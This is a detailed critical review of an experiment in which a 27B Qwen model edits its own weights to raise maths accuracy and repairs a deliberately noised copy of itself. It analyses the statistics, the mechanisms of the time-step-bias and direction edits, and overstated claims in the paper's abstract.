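The formula shrinks whatever the block adds along $u$, in either direction, so it does not push answers towards finishing. An output of (−2, 3), which points towards the finished answers, becomes (−1.9, 3). Replacing $u$ with $-u$ gives exactly the same edit. The model wrote that it had succeeded by removing an "excessive reasoning" direction, but it had removed only a little of that direction and just as much of the opposite one. The edit changed the two matrices by only 0.6% and 0.1% of their overall size, and the other 63 layers could still write along $u$ as before.

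The model used its last three runs for paired tests of this edit, with three answers per problem. Each test included all the problems from the previous test.

| Problems | Accuracy without the edit | Accuracy with the edit | Answers gained | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.7% | 15.0% | 4 | 2 |
| 30 | 13.3% | 14.4% | 6 | 5 |
| 39 | 20.5% | 29.1% | 14 | 4 |

Fan and colleagues averaged all the answers to each of the 39 problems and found that accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6% after the edit. Twelve problems improved and two got worse (p = 0.009). Most of the gain appeared only in the last test, where the net change rose from one answer to ten although 30 of the 39 problems were the same as before. Either the nine new problems suited the edit unusually well or the extra gain was noise between runs. The model had no runs left to check, and it submitted the edit.

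### Why seven points became one

On the 490 held-out problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. Out of 3,920 answers, the edited model got 289 right that the unedited model got wrong, and 247 wrong that the unedited model got right, for a net gain of 42.

Part of the drop from 7.3 points to 1.1 comes from the token limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, an otherwise correct answer that needs 4,200 counts as wrong, so an edit that shortens it slightly can make it count as right. With a limit of 16,384, the same answer already counts as right without the edit. The held-out evaluation used the longer limit, which only a third of the unedited model's answers hit, so there was less to gain from shortening them.

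The first number is also likely to be too high because the model tried a series of edits on practice problems and kept the one that did best. The best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. The model was told to keep an edit only if it helped on problems not used to choose it, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the session had also used the 39 problems to find the edit. The practice set had 3,000 problems, and a single run could have tested the edit on 256 fresh ones.

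The 7.3-point gain was imprecise anyway because there were so few problems. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gain on similar problems could have been anywhere from about 1 to 13 points.

Hu and colleagues found the same shrinkage with a much stronger editor, Astra. It edited Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B for seven sets of tasks, with 50 runs of the smaller model per search. In all 14 searches in their main comparison, the change on held-out problems was smaller than the best gain on practice problems. In maths, one edit to the 9B model gained 29.7 points on a practice batch but lost 0.35 points on MATH-500. This example exaggerates the shrinkage because the unedited model already scored 97.7% on MATH-500 and could hardly improve. In six of their 16 searches, Astra kept the original weights, much as the 27B model did in its first session.

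The held-out gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence of a real improvement. The p-value was 0.038, so an edit with no effect would produce a gain at least this large about once in 26 tries. When Fan and colleagues dropped the eight held-out problems that reworded practice problems, the p-value rose to 0.045, just below their threshold of 0.05. Their test was also one-sided, so it counted only gains as evidence against chance. A test that also counted losses would give a p-value of roughly 0.08, and the corresponding 95% interval for the gain runs from just below zero to a little over 2 points.

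The edit probably helps a little. Fan and colleagues had fixed the test in advance and evaluated only this edit from the first protocol, so they didn't pick a lucky result from several. But a result this close to the threshold could easily fail to repeat, and even if it holds, the gain is too small for a user to notice. For comparison, when Astra checked its main maths edit of the 0.8B model on 1,152 fresh practice problems, the edited model gained 377 correct answers and lost 19.

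The edited model gave a net 42 more correct answers than the unedited model, and 41 of these came from finishing before it ran out of tokens. It correctly finished 276 answers on which the unedited model had run out, while the unedited model correctly finished 235 on which the edited model had run out. There is therefore no sign that the model got better at maths itself.

The paper's examples of this edit make it look stronger than the totals do. Fan and colleagues show three easy problems on which the unedited model finds the answer and then repeats itself until it reaches the limit, while the edited model stops and answers. They chose these from problems on which the unedited model had looped in two separate runs. If we also count problems on which it looped in only one run, the 200 problems they searched include 14 such cases, and six in which the edited model loops and the unedited one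 answers correctly.

### How much people supplied

The 27B model made its own decisions in both sessions, but it made them inside a procedure that people had designed.

| Step | What the researchers supplied | What the model chose in the second session |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The share of answers that were right, ran out of tokens or looped, and advice to study failed answers first | To treat the failure as verbosity |
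| Comparison | Access to hidden states, and a function for the difference between two groups' averages | To compare 20 finished with 20 unfinished answers |
| Edit | Functions that list a layer's output matrices and remove a direction from a matrix | Layer 8 and a strength of 5% |
| Testing | The paired test, and advice to try several strengths | Which problems to use and which edits to drop |

The final edit is more or less the three functions in the table plus a fourth helper, which scales a vector to length one. In the second session, every edit the model tried changed a direction in output matrices, and all but one weakened it. The helper functions probably had something to do with that.

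In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, Astra had no such helper and tried a wider range of edits. It switched off whole attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block, and in one case multiplied a single column of a matrix by −32. Astra is a far stronger model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the helper. But Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, also supplied the same formula as a tool when they had Qwen3.8-27B edit itself, and they state that their prompt suggested how to use it.

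More guidance doesn't always produce a better edit. Hu and colleagues ran three searches for a maths edit of the 0.8B model. In one, the instructions focused on loops until the search was nearly over, and the edit raised the model's MATH-500 score by only 5.0 points. The edits from the other two searches, which had a broad goal, raised it by 29.5 and 27.3 points. With only one or two searches of each kind, the difference could be due to chance.

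Another doubt is whether the model found its edit by reasoning, as claimed, or by trial and error. Marasini and colleagues tried to rule out trial and error in WeightBench by limiting the tests. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, raises the same worry about edits that improve a benchmark. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, without tools. When Ahmed reordered the output labels of one classifier, Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but every meaning it gave to a pair of classes was wrong. Similarly, the 27B model's arithmetic could be right while its explanation, an "excessive reasoning" direction, is wrong.

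A comparison with random edits would help settle this. Hu and colleagues included one in their main maths search, on 48 problems. The 0.8B model solved 6 unedited, 20 with Astra's edit, and 10 with an edit of the same size in a random direction. Astra's direction mattered, though a random one did surprisingly well. *Self-WSP* (2026), another study of models that edit themselves, goes further by comparing the model's edits with a random search that gets the same number of valid edits. Fan and colleagues compared the layer-8 edit only with the unedited model. Because the gain was only 1.1 points, a random edit of the same size at layer 8 would have been a particularly useful control.

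Fan and colleagues have a reply to the charge that people did the important work. The 2B, 4B and 9B models had the same task, advice and helper functions and started from the same kind of failure, yet none of them improved itself. They think a larger model is better at the experiment around the edit, which involves deciding what to measure, which results to believe and when to give up. The two sessions fit this explanation quite well. The 27B model abandoned its late-layer edits after poor test results, and it withdrew its first edit because of a broader test it had chosen to run.

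The reply shows that the help was not enough on its own, but not whether the 27B model needed it. Testing that would require running the 27B model without the advice and the direction helper, and the researchers report no such session. The edit behind the later 6.6-point gain involves no direction, which is some indirect evidence that the model can do without the formula.

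## Eight sessions and the 6.6-point gain

After the 1.1-point gain from the layer-8 edit, Fan and colleagues changed the rules and ran eight more sessions in which the 27B model edited its own weights. The model withdrew in five of them and submitted an edit in three. Two of the submitted edits clearly raised accuracy on the 490 held-out problems, one by 4.0 points and the other by 6.6.

### What the second protocol changed

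The model again had 20 runs, 200 code runs and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, but it now had three hours instead of two and a half. The eight sessions differ only in the random seed used to generate the model's replies, so they are eight attempts at the same task.

The researchers sealed the Python environment so the model's code could no longer open the held-out problems. A run can also test up to four saved edits side by side with the unedited model, using the same problems and seeds. Fan and colleagues ask the model to test the parts of an edit separately and keep only those that help. In its first session, the model had bundled changes to ten matrices into one edit, so a harmful change could have cancelled out a useful one.

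These side-by-side tests are small, though. A run now produces at most 128 answers, down from 512. If four edits and the unedited model share them, each gets about 25. Suppose an edit changes whether an answer is right in 16% of cases, as the winning edit did in the final evaluation. On 25 problems with one answer each, the standard error of the measured gain is then roughly

$$\sqrt{0.16/25} = 0.08$$

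or 8 points. Such a test exposes an edit that wrecks the model, but it can't tell a gain of 2 points from a gain of 6. Testing a single edit on 64 problems still leaves a standard error of about 5 points.

The final check on reserved practice problems is therefore the most useful addition. It uses 256 problems, with two answers per problem from each version of the model, which lowers the standard error to between 1.2 and 1.5 points. The model can't tune an edit to these problems, unlike the 39 it used to judge the layer-8 edit. Like the old tests, though, the check is weakened by a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

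Fan and colleagues had already run two sessions under an earlier version of these rules, with larger runs of the model, and the model submitted no edit in either. They report all of the first eight sessions under the final version. Across all ten sessions, the model submitted an edit in three.

### Five withdrawals and three submissions

Three of the five withdrawals came before the final check, because every edit the model tried had failed its own tests. In the other two, the model had kept an edit but withdrew it when the final check showed almost no gain. The researchers did not evaluate withdrawn edits on the held-out problems.

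| Session | Runs used | Edit the model kept | Change in the check (points) | Decision | Held-out change (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | Time-step bias +3.0 in 7 linear-attention layers | +2.5 | Submit | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | 19 | Layer 63, five times the projection on a direction subtracted | +6.6 | Submit | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 3 | 18 | None | – | Withdraw | – |
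| 4 | 13 | None | – | Withdraw | – |
| 5 | 17 | Log decay rate +0.5 in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdraw | – |
| 6 | 18 | Log decay rate −0.5 in 9 layers between 40 and 50 | +0.2 | Withdraw | – |
| 7 | 20 | None | – | Withdraw | – |
| 8 | 15 | Time-step bias +0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | +2.5 | Submit | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

The model's decisions look sensible. It submitted edits whose measured effect in the check was about two standard errors or more above zero, and it withdrew the two whose effect was indistinguishable from zero.

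Session 1's edit probably does very little. Its p-value is 0.25, so an edit with no effect would do at least as well one time in four. The evidence for the edits from sessions 2 and 8 is much stronger. Their p-values are below 0.00001, and they stay below 0.0001 without the eight problems that were reworded practice problems. Session 8's edit gained 439 correct answers and lost 182, and session 2's gained 403 and lost 246. Testing three edits raises the chance that one looks effective by luck, but tripling p-values this small to correct for that makes no practical difference.

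Fan and colleagues planned to check the session 8 results twice, the second time after eight more answers per problem, but they needed only the first check. Because checking twice raises the chance of a false positive, they lowered the significance threshold for each check from 0.05 to 0.0294.

Before this evaluation, each submitted edit had to do better than the unedited model on the first 200 held-out problems, which do not overlap with the 490. The unedited model got 53.5% right over two runs, and the edits from sessions 1, 2 and 8 got 57.8%, 62.3% and 63.0%. Session 1's edit scored more than four points above the unedited model on these 200 problems, but only half a point above it on the 490.

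The researchers then retested both models, using 16 new seeds, on the problems that only one of them had solved in both runs. For session 8, there were seven such problems, all solved by the edited model, and its advantage held on every one. This is better evidence than the usual side-by-side comparison of two answers because it rules out luck on each problem separately.

This evidence makes the 6.6 points believable as a measurement of one edit on these problems, but the number is much too high as a forecast for a single session. If we count a withdrawal as a gain of zero, the average over the eight sessions is about 1.4 points. Someone with one GPU and three hours will probably gain nothing. With enough time and compute for eight sessions and a large test afterwards, they could keep the best edit.

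### How adding 0.5 makes the layers forget faster

The winning edit changes how long most of the model's layers retain information from earlier text. According to the specification from Qwen, the Alibaba team that developed the model, each group of four layers has three with linear attention and one with ordinary attention, so 48 of the 64 layers use linear attention and 16 use ordinary attention.

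An ordinary attention block stores a record of every earlier token and can look up any of them. The record grows with the text, so long texts take a lot of memory and computation. A linear-attention block instead keeps a set of fixed-size tables, so it has to overwrite or discard earlier information as it processes the text. The Qwen model uses Gated DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by Songlin Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh. Each Gated DeltaNet block has 48 parallel heads, each with its own table of 128 × 128 numbers.

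At every token, a head updates its table $S$ as follows:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Here $k_t$ is a key, and $v_t$ is the value the head stores under it. The number $\beta_t$ sets how completely the new value replaces what the table held under that key. The decay factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, shrinks everything already in the table. At 0.99, for example, old content loses 1% of its strength with each new token.

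The winning edit acts on $\alpha_t$, which the head computes like this:

$$\alpha_t = \exp\left(-A \,\ln\left(1 + e^{\,a_t + b}\right)\right)$$

The model calculates $a_t$ from the current token, so the table can decay more at some points in a text than at others. The decay rate $A$ and the time-step bias $b$ are fixed weights. The name "time step" comes from older designs that treat a text as a process in continuous time. The logarithm in the formula stands for the time between two tokens. A larger $b$ lengthens every step, so more of the table decays.

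For example, suppose $A = 1$, a head has $a_t + b = -5$ at every token, and we add 0.5 to $b$.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| $a_t + b$ | −5 | −4.5 |
| Length of the time step, $\ln(1 + e^{a_t+b})$ | 0.0067 | 0.0110 |
| Decay factor $\alpha_t$ | 0.9933 | 0.9890 |
| Strength left after 100 tokens | 51% | 33% |
| Tokens until half the strength is gone | 103 | 63 |

The decay factor moves by less than half a percentage point, but the change compounds with every token. Adding 0.5 makes this head's step about 1.65 times as long, close to the upper limit of $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. The step grows less where $a_t + b$ is large, by only 16% at a value of 3. The edit is therefore strongest in heads with short time steps, which tend to hold information the longest.

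With one bias per head, the edit changes 48 × 48 = 2,304 numbers, or about one weight in 12 million. It is also easy to describe and undo, an advantage over most changes that training makes.

The same formula explains the other edits in the table. The log decay rate is the logarithm of $A$, so adding 0.5 to it multiplies $A$ by 1.65, and subtracting 0.5 divides $A$ by the same number. Session 5 therefore made one layer forget faster and session 6 made nine layers forget more slowly, yet both scored +0.2 on the check. Session 1 went in the same direction as session 8, but made a very large change in a few layers. In the example head, adding 3.0 to the bias would cut the time to lose half the strength from 103 tokens to about 5. Four of the five edits the model kept changed the speed of forgetting, and only the small change in every linear-attention layer clearly helped.

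It's less clear why it helped. The model's explanation is that the layers decay faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less. That is plausible, because old, abandoned attempts at a problem would fade sooner from the tables. However, the 16 ordinary attention layers can still look up every earlier token, including those attempts. If session 6 had come out best instead, an equally simple story could have explained why slower forgetting helps.

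### A direction that changes sign

Session 2 used the more familiar tool. The model read its hidden states on finished and unfinished practice answers, took the direction in which they differ, and applied the formula for weakening a direction to the two output matrices of layer 63, the last layer. But it used a strength of 5, where the layer-8 edit had used 0.05:

$$W' = W - 5\,uu^{\top}W$$

A strength of 5 reverses the component along $u$ and makes it four times as large, rather than weakening it. A block that would have added $c$ along $u$ now adds $c - 5c = -4c$. With $u = (1, 0)$, for example, an output of (2, 3) becomes (−8, 3). A strength of 1 would remove the component, and a strength of 2 would flip its sign without changing its size.

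Whether the edit makes an answer more likely to finish depends on what layer 63 added before it. If the layer usually added something typical of unfinished answers, the edited layer adds four times as much of what is typical of finished ones. If the layer usually added something typical of finished answers, the edit makes finishing less likely. In the evaluation, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 28.8%.

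The edit's location also matters. Only the final normalisation and the output layer come after layer 63, so an edit there acts almost directly on the next-token probabilities. It might work mainly by making a few tokens more likely, such as the marker that ends the reasoning. The effect of session 2's edit depends on what the layer computes at each token, and a model that merely stopped early would be unlikely to gain four points, so this isn't the crude early stop that the task forbids. But the edit may do more to change how readily the model stops than to repair the reasoning behind the failure.

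### Where the extra correct answers come from

Both successful edits reduced the number of answers that ran out of tokens. Fan and colleagues report the share of such answers and accuracy. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures by subtraction and division.

| Version of the model | Ran out of tokens | Correct | Finished but wrong | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
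| Unedited | 33.6% | 57.2% | 9.2% | 86.1% |
| Edit from session 2 | 28.8% | 61.3% | 9.9% | 86.1% |
| Edit from session 8 | 26.1% | 63.8% | 10.1% | 86.3% |

The unedited model finished 66.4% of its answers and got 57.2% of all answers right, so about 86% of its finished answers were correct. For session 8, the figures were 73.9% and 63.8%, which again gives about 86%. The simplest reading is that the edit helps the model reach the end of its reasoning more often but doesn't change how well it does maths.

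This is not proof, because the two versions finished different sets of problems. Session 8's edit produced a net 294 more finished answers and 257 more correct ones. If about 87% of the additional answers were correct, they account for the whole gain. But the unedited model failed to finish them, so they probably belong to harder problems on average. If only 60% were correct, they would account for 176 of the 257, and the other 81 would have to come from better reasoning by the edited model on problems that both versions finish. The totals are consistent with either case.

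There is some reason to prefer the first explanation. Some unfinished answers already contain the right result, so a high success rate among those that now finish wouldn't be surprising. Nearly the whole gain from the layer-8 edit also came from finishing in time. Counting how many of session 8's 439 gained and 182 lost answers involved running out of tokens would mostly settle the question.

The edit also did more than stop the model from repeating itself. Only 5.6% of the unedited model's answers to these problems ended in a loop, but the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell by 7.5 points. Even if the edit removed every loop, at least 1.9 points of that fall came from answers that were long but not repetitive. "Gets stuck less" may still be true if it includes reasoning that wanders without repeating the same text.

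How much an edit like this helps depends on the token limit, which was low here. Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 tokens for most queries and 81,920 for benchmarks on difficult problems, such as those in maths competitions. Fan and colleagues allowed 16,384 in the evaluation and 4,096 in the sessions. On the 256 practice problems used in the starting diagnosis, raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 increased the unedited model's accuracy from 18.8% to 61.7%.

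Raising the token limit again would presumably add less, since the problems that remain unfinished are harder. Still, if only a fifth of the answers that ran out of tokens in the evaluation finished correctly with more room, the unedited model would gain 6.7 points, slightly more than the best edit gave it. Qwen reports 92.0% for the same model on the February 2025 round of HMMT, a demanding student competition. That isn't comparable with 57.2%, because the problems and settings differ, but it suggests that the unedited model is far better at competition maths than its score here implies.

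### Whether accuracy only rises

In the abstract, Fan and colleagues write that "over eight consecutive sessions its accuracy only rises", with each edit improving on the last. Taken literally, this describes the scores correctly. The base model scored 57.2%, and the submitted edits scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, in session order. Each submitted edit replaces the previous one, so the accuracy of the model in use rises at each step.

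But no edit built on another. Session 8 began with the same published weights as session 1, in a sealed environment with no access to the earlier edits or notes. It is as if three people each tried to improve the same original recipe, and the third happened to do best.

Three unrelated edits would produce steadily rising scores one time in six. The sessions differ only in their random seeds, so all six possible orders of three different scores were equally likely, and only one of them rises throughout. The first increase is also too small to distinguish from no change.

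The procedure also had nothing to prevent a fall in accuracy, because the final check compares a new edit with the unedited model, not with the edit already in use. If the same three edits had come in reverse order, the model would still have submitted each one, and accuracy would have gone from 63.8% to 61.3% and then to 57.8%. A rule that kept only the best edit so far would make a fall impossible, but under that rule, a steady rise would not be evidence about the model.

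The check would also be a poor basis for that rule. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points in the check, but they gained 0.5 and 6.6 points on the held-out problems. Session 2's edit gained the most in the check, 6.6 points, but only 4.0 on the held-out problems, so picking one of the three edits from the check alone would have meant missing the best one, session 8's.

Part of the mismatch is noise, but the check's 95% interval for session 8 runs from about 0.1 to 4.9, which excludes the later 6.6. The most likely other cause is the difference in token limits. The check stops at 4,096 tokens, and an edit that changes how long the layers retain information might matter more later in a long answer. If so, the check measures something slightly different from what the evaluation measures, and adding more reserved problems wouldn't fix that.

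In the earlier version of the abstract, on Hugging Face, Fan and colleagues wrote of "each edit replacing the last", which describes the procedure accurately. The later version has "each edit improving on the last", which readers could more easily mistake for a claim that each session improved the previous session's model.

Even the earlier wording led at least one journalist to that conclusion. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, wrote that "the gains compounded". Faisal also attributed the 6.6 points to weakening the direction between finished and unfinished answers. The layer-8 edit used that method and gained 1.1 points, while the 6.6 points came from the time-step bias. The mistake is understandable, since the earlier abstract gives the 6.6-point gain near the beginning, describes the weakened direction near the end, and never mentions the bias.

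For gains to compound, a session would have to start from the edited weights, which Fan and colleagues list among their future directions. A simpler experiment would be to apply the edits from sessions 2 and 8 together, which is possible because they change different weights. The combination might help more than either edit alone, or the two edits might correct mostly the same answers.

### Comparisons that would show how much the edit is worth

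The researchers compared each edit with the unedited model under identical settings, which is the right way to test whether the edit works. This comparison doesn't show whether the edit is a good way to get the improvement, since most of the alternatives are simple and some need almost no resources.

The most obvious alternative to the edit is a higher token limit, which uses extra computation on every difficult answer. The edit takes a few hours once and adds no computation per answer, a clear advantage that Fan and colleagues rightly emphasize. It may even save computation, because fewer answers run to the limit. Still, a user would want to know what the edit adds at 32,768 or 81,920 tokens. If the gain disappears there, the edit is a way to save tokens, and the natural measure of its value would be how many it saves at equal accuracy.

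A user could also add a sentence to the prompt that states the limit and asks for an answer before it. Or a program could end the reasoning shortly before the limit and have the model write down its best answer. Fan and colleagues cite methods of this kind but don't test one against their edits. Such a comparison would be a demanding test of the edits, because the method needs no search through the weights and would recover exactly those answers in which the model has already found the result.

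The sampling settings also matter. For general tasks with long reasoning, Qwen suggests a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared in the answer. Qwen says a penalty can reduce endless repetition, though a high one sometimes causes the model to mix languages or perform slightly worse. The Illinois researchers used a temperature of 0.6 and list no penalty among their settings. Qwen recommends these values for precise coding tasks, so they are a reasonable choice, but they leave out a standard remedy for repetition, which is part of the problem the edits address.

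The most informative comparison for the winning edit would be a plain search over the same time-step bias. The edit adds one number throughout the bias, so a short script could try every value other than zero from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.25, test each on the reserved problems, and keep the best. That makes eight edits, few enough for two runs of the side-by-side test, although the runs would have to be larger to give a clear answer. If many values between 0.25 and 1 worked about equally well, the model's reasoning mattered mostly for choosing what to change. That would still be a real contribution, since the model has hundreds of tables and vectors of weights and the time-step bias is not an obvious place to look. If only values very close to 0.5 helped, the choice of number would need explaining too, and the model could hardly have found it with its small tests except by luck.

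Testing whether self-rewriting could replace some training requires a comparison with fine-tuning that uses the same amount of compute. Syed trained a 0.8B model on its own correct answers for a few minutes, and the results suggest that gradient training deals well with unfinished reasoning. Training the 27B model takes far more memory, so the same approach may not work for it on a single GPU. The amount of compute to allow for fine-tuning also depends on whether one counts only the winning session, which had a three-hour limit, or all eight sessions and the separate evaluation that the researchers needed to identify the best edit. Most of the sessions produced nothing.

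The evidence for these edits comes entirely from maths problems with short, checkable answers. The researchers ran six image benchmarks on a repaired copy of the model, but they report no test outside maths for the edits from sessions 2 and 8. A test on long documents would be useful for session 8, because its edit makes three quarters of the model's layers forget faster. The model accepts texts of up to 262,144 tokens, and it could lose a detail from the beginning that matters at the end. The 16 ordinary attention layers might compensate for this. Qwen publishes the unedited model's scores on two long-text benchmarks, AA-LCR and LongBench v2, which could serve as a baseline.

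## Repairing a deliberately damaged copy

In five of the eight sessions under the second protocol, the 27B model submitted no edit. It may have missed a good edit, or the failure may have no cause in the weights that an edit could remove. To separate the two explanations, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model in a way they knew an edit could fix, then asked the model to repair it. The copy's accuracy on 200 held-out maths problems rose from 0% to 33.0%, a little over half of the base model's 58.5%.

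### Eight rows of noise

Fan and colleagues damaged the output matrix of the MLP block in layer 30. Each row of this matrix produces one of the numbers that the block adds to the hidden state. They picked eight neighbouring rows at random, 139,264 weights in all, and overwrote them with noise. The noise had a standard deviation of about 2.2, which is 200 times the matrix's normal value of about 0.011.

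They settled on this strength before the repair session, after trying three strengths on 24 easy problems with four answers each.

| Noise, relative to the normal spread | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No damage | 69.8% |
| 20 times | 70.8% |
| 60 times | 66.7% |
| 200 times | 0.0% |

With only 96 answers per version, the differences among the first three rows could easily be chance. The model can apparently do without what the eight rows normally contribute, and it tolerates a lot of noise in their place. An editor can therefore get the copy working by shrinking the noise, without recovering the lost weights.

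At full strength, the copy got all 64 problems in its starting diagnosis wrong. About 30% of the answers ended in loops, and most of the others were short stretches of broken text. The copy also lost track of numbers, in one answer restating 11/125 and then writing 1/125. A likely reason for the collapse is that each layer rescales the hidden state to a standard size before using it, so if eight of its numbers are enormous, all the others shrink to almost nothing.

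Fan and colleagues told the model that some values in the copy were corrupted, as a memory or hardware fault might do, but not which values or how. The model read and tested only the damaged copy's weights, but it ran on its own undamaged ones. This is closer to a working robot repairing its broken twin than to "a broken robot that fixes itself", the comparison in the abstract. Judging by its answers to the maths problems, the damaged copy could hardly have written the code for its own repair.

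### From the wrong layers to the right matrix

The model first examined the copy's hidden states. Their values grew from about 0.5 in layer 0 to about 225 in layer 63, and some were invalid numbers. The model guessed that corrupted weights in the earliest layers were making the values grow uncontrollably. The evidence was weak because hidden states usually grow with depth in undamaged models too, and the model had no undamaged copy for comparison.

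Its first edits followed this guess, and none helped. After one that capped unusually large weights, the share of answers that ran out of tokens rose from 31.2% to 68.8%. The model then turned from the hidden states to the weights themselves. For the MLP output matrix of every layer and the output matrix of every linear-attention block, 112 matrices in all, it compared the largest weight with the typical one:

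$$r(W) = \frac{\max |W_{ij}|}{\mathrm{median}\,|W_{ij}|}$$

A few huge weights greatly raise the maximum but hardly change the median, so the ratio is good for detecting a small block of extreme values. It was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 for any other matrix.

The model identified the layer-30 matrix as an extreme outlier, but it also wrote that the corruption was "systematic across nearly all layers". Healthy matrices also contain some weights far above their median, and the model mistook these for damage. Its next edit capped the weights in layers 30 and 0 at five times the median. More answers then ran out of tokens, so the model dropped the edit. That test may have been misleading, since most of the damaged copy's answers broke off early and a copy that had started to reason again could also run out of tokens more often.

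The model then tried a gentler cap. With $m$ as the median size of the weights in a matrix, the rule is

$$W'_{ij} = \mathrm{sign}(W_{ij})\,\min\left(|W_{ij}|,\; 15\,m\right)$$

In the damaged matrix, $m$ is about 0.0072, so the cap is 0.108. A noise value of 2.2 becomes 0.108, a value of −5 becomes −0.108, and an ordinary weight of 0.02 stays as it is. The model applied the rule to the layer-30 matrix and to 19 output matrices in layers 0 to 10.

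In the next test, a quarter of the edited copy's answers were correct and none ended in a loop. The model also tried resetting some parameters in the linear-attention layers, but the results got worse, so it removed the reset. In a final test at the full 16,384 tokens, the edited copy gained 16 correct answers and lost none, and the model submitted the edit.

### Nineteen changes too many

After the session, Fan and colleagues split the repair into two parts and applied each to the damaged copy separately.

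| Version | Problems solved, of 200 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 117 | 58.5% |
| Damaged copy | 0 | 0.0% |
| All 20 matrices capped | 66 | 33.0% |
| Only the layer-30 matrix capped | 110 | 55.0% |
| Only the other 19 matrices capped | 1 | 0.5% |

Capping the layer-30 matrix alone makes the copy almost as good as the base model. It fails 22 problems that the base model solves and solves 15 that the base model fails, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model had therefore found the cause of the failure. Its other 19 changes repaired nothing and lowered accuracy from 55.0% to 33.0%.

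The edit altered 158,399 weights, while the 20 matrices together contain more than a billion. The damaged rows contain only 139,264 weights, so at least 19,135 of the altered weights were healthy.

A few large weights can matter a great deal in some models. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that setting a handful of previously identified weights to zero raised OLMo-7B's perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. But in five other models, zeroing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect. Capping is also milder than zeroing, and Fan and colleagues don't report which of the 19 matrices did the harm. Such weights are therefore only a possible explanation for the lost 22 points.

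The model could have found the problem by testing the layer-30 change alone. It had eight of its 20 runs left, but the session had reached its time limit. The second protocol includes advice that addresses this mistake, which is to test the parts of an edit separately.

### The same repair on images

Qwen3.5 also accepts images, but the model designed and tested its repair using only text problems. Fan and colleagues fixed the evaluation in advance, then ran the repaired copy on 100 problems from each of six image benchmarks, with one answer per problem. The last column shows the repaired copy's accuracy divided by the base model's.

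| Benchmark | Base model | Damaged copy | Repaired copy | Share of base accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (maths with figures) | 86% | 3% | 67% | 78% |
| MathVerse (maths shown in an image) | 76% | 0% | 55% | 72% |
| MMStar (general visual questions) | 73% | 4% | 60% | 82% |
| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 89% | 14% | 69% | 78% |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 89% | 23% | 81% | 91% |
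| ScreenSpot-v2 (clicking the right part of a screen) | 93% | 0% | 89% | 96% |
| All six | 84.3% | 7.3% | 70.2% | 83% |

The model solved 388 of the 600 problems only after the repair and 11 only before it. This rules out the possibility that it had merely fitted its edit to the practice problems. The transfer isn't surprising, though, because text and images pass through the same layer 30, so the noise ruined both and shrinking it helps both.

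The abstract gives the image result, "over 80% of the original accuracy", and omits the maths score of 33.0%, which is 56% of the base model's. Both figures are correct, but anyone who read only the abstract would overestimate the repair on maths, the task the model was working on.

It is unclear why the copy recovers so much more on images. The 19 unnecessary changes may cause small errors that add up over a long chain of reasoning, whereas choosing where to click takes little reasoning. The low share for MathVerse fits this explanation. Another possible factor is that POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half of them right. Running the image benchmarks with only the layer-30 matrix capped would help explain the difference, but Fan and colleagues report no such test.

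### What the copy got back

The repair did not restore any of the 139,264 weights in the damaged rows to its original value, and the new values are uncorrelated with the originals. About 96% of the noise values were beyond the cap, so the rows now consist almost entirely of 0.108 and −0.108 in random order.

Fan and colleagues measure the overall size of the eight rows by their norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It was 3.85 in the base model, 825 in the damaged copy and 39.7 after the repair. The repaired rows are still about ten times their original size and still contain noise. But the earlier test had shown no harm from noise at 20 times the normal spread, which would have a norm of about 83. The cap works because it brings the noise well below the level that disrupts the rest of the model.

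No editor could have recovered the original values from the copy alone, because the noise had replaced them completely. Other faults preserve some information about the original values. Aluguvelly (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, multiplied rows of weights in two small image-and-text models by unknown factors and had GPT-6 Astra try to repair them. In most sessions Astra made a repair in the ordinary sense, working out the factors and dividing by them to restore the exact original weights. The 27B model in the Illinois experiment instead mostly silenced a broken part that the copy could do without.

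The simplest way to silence the part is to set the eight rows to zero. Zeroed rows would be 3.85 away from the originals, while the capped rows are 39.9 away, so zeroing would probably work at least as well. Fan and colleagues don't report trying it. I expect a comparison would show that the main difficulty was finding the matrix and that the choice of cap hardly mattered.

The damaged matrix was easier to find because the fault was so conspicuous. The largest weight grows in proportion to the noise. With noise at 60 times the normal spread, the matrix would have had a ratio of about 420 and would still have stood out. At 20 times, the ratio would have been about 140, below the 162.3 of a healthy matrix, but the copy still worked at that noise level. With this type of damage, noise strong enough to break the model is also easy to see. Even so, the smaller Qwen models failed to repair copies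 with equally strong noise.

Milder noise can be harmful and hard to find. Aluguvelly also added noise of three to six times the normal spread to 1% of the weights in one matrix. Astra found this noise at first, but only because the damaged weights had more binary digits than the healthy ones. After Aluguvelly rounded the extra digits away, which didn't change the models' answers to the test questions, no session found the noise. In one set of sessions on the larger model, correcting the rescaled rows but leaving the noise gave 53 correct answers out of 96, while a session that also removed the noise reached 73.

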